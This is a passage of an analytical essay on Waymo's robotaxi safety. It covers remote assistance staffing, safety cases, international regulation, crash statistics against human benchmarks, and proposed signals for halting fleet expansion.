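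Three days after that law took effect, Fourth of July crowds and traffic jammed the city again. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how idling Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours. A fix for dark signals does not prevent empty batteries, though in both events many cars had the same problem at once. San Francisco's mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a proposal for federal standards against blocking first responders. Koopman goes further, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should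 demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

### Whether remote staff are permanent

Koopman expects robotaxis to need remote staff for a long time, except within very narrow operating limits. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports business research with a similar conclusion, that robotaxis spread the driver's work across other jobs without removing it.

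The companies see the need for remote assistance shrinking. They told Markey that their systems can do all the driving safely without it. Pony AI's finance chief, quoted by Longport, calls the number of cars per assistant one of the main measures of a Level 4 service, and the company was aiming for 30 by the end of 2025, up from 20. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that Chinese regulators once required about one remote operator for every three cars and have since relaxed the rule. It takes Waymo's ratio as proof that the system handles the vast majority of situations itself.

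The ratio rules out the idea that people are secretly driving Waymo's cars, but it doesn't show how long the cars will need human help. Even in World B, where new hazards practically never run out, a fleet driving four million miles a week would meet about 20 new kinds of hazard an hour after its first 200 million miles. At five minutes each, two people could handle them. Most of the 70 are therefore probably answering routine confirmations. I expect better software to reduce that work, leaving a small staff for crashes, blocked cars and new situations.

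In the invented example above, 35 assistants are busy on an ordinary evening, but answering every request without delay during the power cut would take 185. A company that cuts its on-call staff to match ordinary evenings improves its ratio but has fewer people to spare in the next emergency.

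## Deciding to release and checking the record in service

Someone at the company has to decide whether all of this, from the scenario data to the staff on call, is enough to carry passengers without a driver. Once the cars are in service, their record tests that decision, though some kinds of failure show up in crash counts much sooner than others.

### The safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that an ADS is safe enough for the surface streets of one city. The developer divides it into narrower claims until each can be tested. One such claim might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus folds its stop arm away. The evidence would include the failure rate in simulated and staged encounters and an estimate of how often the cars meet a stopped bus. The developer also has to explain why that evidence is sufficient, for instance why the simulated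 children move enough like real ones.

This structure makes it easier to see what a software change affects. Waymo's update of August 2025 changed how its cars predicted the movements of other road users, and the cars began to pass stopped school buses. A well-kept safety case would have linked its claim about school buses to the prediction software, so engineers would have retested that claim after the change. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo's safety case had such a link.

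UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped to write, lists the topics that a safety case for a driverless vehicle has to address. It asks developers to attach measurements to their claims, with a limit for each, so that they find out in service when a claim is false. It doesn't set a crash rate or a number of test miles, and a developer can follow it and still choose limits that are too loose.

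The top claim is usually worded as "absence of unreasonable risk". *Risk Management Core* (2023), which proposes a vocabulary for risk in automated driving, treats "reasonable", "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms for risk below a limit set by acceptance criteria. The claim therefore means little until someone chooses those criteria. The criteria also have to allow for the risk that remains when the car behaves exactly as specified, because it shares the road with people who make mistakes.

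Waymo checks each candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behavior and the company's operations, and uses its safety case to examine whether that process is good enough. Waymo (2026) cites a paper that sets out the formal criteria. Under one criterion that the company has described in detail, the candidate may not have more simulated collisions or serious injuries than a model of an attentive driver. According to Kusano and colleagues, the report on these tests explains how the new ODD differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company then monitors whether the cars meet the metrics it used to approve the release. Waymo sets the criteria, gathers the evidence and makes the decision, so outsiders learn mainly from the cars' record whether the criteria were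 strict enough.

### Taking the safety driver out in stages

Companies usually remove the safety driver from a few cars in a small area first, then carry employees, then the public, and then add cars, hours and streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 2.46 million in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024.

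A first stage this short, like one of California's 50,000-mile testing phases, can't prove much. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.5 in 70,000 miles. A car twice as dangerous would have a 39% chance of completing the stage without an injury crash. A car ten times as dangerous would almost certainly have an injury crash, but would have only about a one in four chance of a serious one. A small first stage therefore exposes a very bad system while limiting injuries, but a moderately bad one can pass.

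### What regulators ask for

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum that writes vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes two texts. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognize one another's approvals. Countries with different systems, such as the United States and Canada, can write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

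According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires an audited safety management system; tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads; a safety case; and monitoring and reporting after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that it sets no single required performance number. That is sensible for a technology with such varied operating limits, but approval will depend heavily on how well each authority can assess a safety case. The FIA, which represents motoring organizations, calls the rules a beginning and not a validation of the technology.

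The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both those rules and the older UN regulation on automated lane keeping define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU rules tie the acceptance criteria to the ODD. They give the example of one death per ten million hours of operation, or one per 250 million miles at an average of 25 mph. By the rule of three, a developer would need to drive 750 million miles without a death to show from driving alone that it meets this criterion. The review adds that neither set of rules makes clear how a developer should handle matters beyond accident statistics.

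Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of careful and competent human drivers, a higher bar than average driving. The government's 2025 timetable put full implementation in the second half of 2027. China began a national pilot scheme in late 2023 in which carmakers and operators apply together for approval, and cities also issue permits. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that outsiders can't check the results because the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Baidu's service had passed 118 million driverless miles by February.

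American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government intervenes mostly after problems occur. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under a standing order since 2021. In January 2025 the agency proposed a voluntary program that would include independent assessments of developers' safety processes. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that disclose it voluntarily.

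### The 271.3 million miles

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage by city. Its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

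| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages. With three crashes, the exact Poisson method gives a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the true average. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1% to 15% of that rate. This treats the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

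The serious-injury reduction was 92% through December 2025, 94% through March 2026 and 95% through June. All three figures are consistent with three serious-injury crashes, so the improvement comes from about 100 million more miles without another counted crash. The count could still rise because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the crash as unknown until it has the report.

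Several recent crashes may be added to the count. The Machine Record, a site that republishes companies' crash reports to NHTSA, has a report titled *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. It also has a June 2026 report from Scottsdale, near Phoenix, where a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light and the SUV's driver was seriously hurt. Its September report describes an SUV that crossed three lanes in Los Angeles and hit a Waymo head-on, and its October report describes a speeding car in Atlanta that hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo. If police records confirm the Scottsdale, Los Angeles and Atlanta crashes, the count would be six. Assuming four million miles a week, the reduction through October would then be about 92%.

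### Deaths

Two people are known to have died by the end of June 2026 in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo entering a parking lot, and another vehicle then hit the rider, according to Understanding AI. These two crashes and the San Francisco police chase of November 2023, in which a fleeing car hit a Waymo and then pedestrians, are probably the three serious crashes in the table, which would mean that another road user started all three.

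Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles driven by people in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. That rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, would produce about six over the distance Waymo has driven, compared with Waymo's count of two. Drivers with that rate would have a 6% chance of two or fewer, so the record favors Waymo but falls short of the usual 95% standard. The 95% range runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more. If the ratio held, Waymo would have three fatal crashes against an expected nine at about 410 million miles, which would meet the standard. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers whole urban regions and no official list of Waymo's fatal crashes confirms the count of two.

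A third death occurred in August 2026, after the cutoff, in Dallas, which is not one of the five areas. An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into a Waymo that had already slowed to about 5 mph. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that police blamed nobody.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles that passenger vehicles drive. It weights the benchmark by location, leaves out freeways, and adds 47% to the injury figure to account for unreported crashes. It does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

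IIHS calculated human injury-crash rates for the same cities without the weighting or the correction, so readers can see what the adjustments do.

| City | Waymo's benchmark, injury crashes per million miles | IIHS human rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 5.3 |

The correction for unreported crashes explains the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles but little of it in San Francisco, where the rest comes mostly from location. IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city. Waymo's choice of comparison area is fairer, but it matters a great deal because San Francisco accounts for 54% of the expected injury crashes and 30% of the miles.

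A deliberately harsh test uses the IIHS rates for human drivers and counts every injury that Waymo reports. On that basis, Waymo has 176 injury crashes in the four cities against 373 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 53%. Unreported human crashes and busy streets would make Waymo look worse in this comparison, so the true reduction is almost certainly larger. The evidence on cyclists is less certain. Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected, but IIHS found three Waymo crashes with cyclists where 2.5 would be expected at its human rate.

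Critics have raised other objections:

- **The bar is too low.** Streetsblog USA (2026) makes this argument, and the average does include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. Even if such drivers had only half as many serious crashes as the average, three against 29 would be a 90% reduction.
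- **Many of the cars are empty.** In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down 82%. This is a good reply.
- **The roads are easy to prepare for.** Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark covers similar roads, so the comparison is fair for them, but it is no evidence about others.

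Teoh and colleagues note that more robotaxi traffic would also reduce the benefit. At Waymo's injury rates, though, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The IIHS result is valuable mainly because it came from a different method. Companies had to report even tiny contacts to NHTSA, while people often don't report crashes at all. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, removed those on private property, under manual control or too trivial to be crashes, and read the remaining 736. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. Only 22% met that standard, including the doubtful cases.

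That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The judgments are subjective, but the researchers did not adjust for unreported human crashes, which favors the human drivers in the comparison.

Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% range for two events runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million, so the cars could have been several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with about 11 injury crashes against 68 expected, so the early figure was probably noise. In San Francisco the reduction was only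 35%, at least partly because of the regional comparison.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Reading every report by hand won't work for a fleet many times larger. Teoh and colleagues want one record per crash, clearer rules on what companies may redact, and mandatory monthly reporting of mileage by location, with and without a safety driver. The 2025 change to the reporting order, which raised the damage threshold, solves only some of these problems.

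### Who hit whom

The remaining injuries are not spread evenly over the types of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing or turning at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
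| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes have the smallest significant reduction and now make up almost half of Waymo's total. In most of them, the Waymo was hit from behind. IIHS found 13 two-vehicle crashes of this kind and two in which the Waymo hit the car ahead. Understanding AI read the reports on 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them the Waymo was hit from behind, half of the time while waiting at a stop sign or light. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes a typical crash from August 2026, in which the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian and police cited the driver behind for following too closely.

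Waymo's driving may still affect these crashes. IIHS reports that Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, but the 95% range runs from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo's larger count suggests a smaller reduction. Human drivers would have been hit in about half of the 169 expected front-to-rear crashes, or 85. If Waymo's 88 crashes split 13 to 2 between being hit and hitting others, as in the IIHS data, its cars were hit about 76 times. They were therefore hit only about 10% less often than human drivers, but ran into others about 86% less often.

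One explanation is that a careful driver can do little about the car behind. Another is that the cars sometimes brake or stop when people don't expect it. Understanding AI found a couple of cases of possibly needless braking, including one where the car had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. A developer could estimate how much each contributes by comparing how hard and how often its cars brake with how human drivers brake in the same places.

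The clearest Waymo errors in these reports were stops in the wrong place. In October 2025 a routing mistake sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. In Scottsdale, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, and then stopped on the foot for more than eight minutes.

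The US 101 crash is not among the 183. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. The contact rule is consistent, but it excludes a kind of harm that a badly placed stop is especially likely to cause.

Some failures are unrelated to driving decisions. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes a Waymo in Austin that lost its front left wheel and slightly injured a passenger.

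### What crash rates miss

The rare situations that caused problems for Waymo in the past year hardly appear in these tables. Its vehicles' 11 entries into closed freeway lanes last fall caused no collisions, and neither did the illegal school-bus passes that it knew about when it filed its recall. The San Francisco power cut delayed an ambulance but added no crashes.

A repeated rule violation can injure people without being detectable in a fleet's crash rate. If a fleet breaks some rule 500 times a year and one violation in 200 injures somebody, the violations add 2.5 injury crashes a year. At its current rate, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year has about 135 injury crashes, and chance alone moves that total by about 12 in either direction.

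*Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) lists other failures that crash rates leave out. A Waymo car held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer moved the car. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo made about 99 calls to 911 for passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers telling them to stop interfering with emergency responders. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that companies need agreed categories for such events before they can count them.

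Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, disagrees in Smart Cities Dive. He wants people to judge the technology by data over millions of miles, not by a viral video or a single incident. He is right about crashes, but repeated entries into closed lanes are also data. To tell how common these errors are, we would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly, which Waymo has not published.

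### When to stop expanding

Before an expansion starts, a developer should choose the signals that would stop it, because each incident looks excusable by itself once the cars are popular. Draft guidance for the UN rules lists "reportable occurrences" in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but that list doesn't establish which occurrences should stop a company from adding cars.

Injury crashes are frequent enough to warn of a bad release. At Waymo's present rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week has about 2.7 a week. If the company paused its expansion whenever it had eight or more in a week, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in three years. If a bad release doubled the rate, the alarm would take five or six weeks on average to go off, and about 15 extra injury crashes would happen in that time. Releasing new software to part of the fleet first reduces the harm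 but delays the alarm.

Serious crashes are so rare that even a doubling of their rate could go unnoticed for years. At three in 271 million miles, the fleet would have one about every 23 weeks. An alarm set to go off at three serious crashes in four weeks would almost never go off by chance, but it would catch only a drastic decline in safety. If the cars became as dangerous as average drivers, it would have about a two-in-three chance of going off in any four-week period.

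A company should act on other signals without waiting for a crash count. The most useful is probably a repeat of a failure the company has declared fixed, because it means the company misunderstood the cause or its tests missed the fault. Waymo finished the freeway recall update on June 29, and its cars were entering closed lanes again in October. A rule requiring Waymo to take its cars off freeways at the first repeat would have prevented most of the 11 entries, and Waymo would have made that decision before California did.

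An expansion should also stop if several cars make the same mistake on the same day, as when seven drove into Bay Area work zones on May 18, or if a car blocks an ambulance or fire engine and staff can't move it within a set time. Before adding cars in a city, the company could test whether its remote staff can keep up when a large part of the fleet needs help at once, and hold the fleet at its current size if they can't.

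For violations, the limit has to be a rate per encounter. Suppose a city's fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a month and the safety case allows one illegal pass per 1,000. A fleet exactly at that limit would have two or more illegal passes in about a quarter of months, but four or more in only about 2%, so four in a month should stop the expansion. The company would need to count the buses its vehicles handled correctly, and use police records or other parties' cameras to find illegal passes its own software missed.

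A regulator can apply rules like these only if it has the mileage, the encounter data and a readable account of each incident. Tesla redacts almost everything in its crash reports to NHTSA, including the description of what happened, according to Understanding AI. The public therefore cannot tell which of the limits, if any, its robotaxi service meets.
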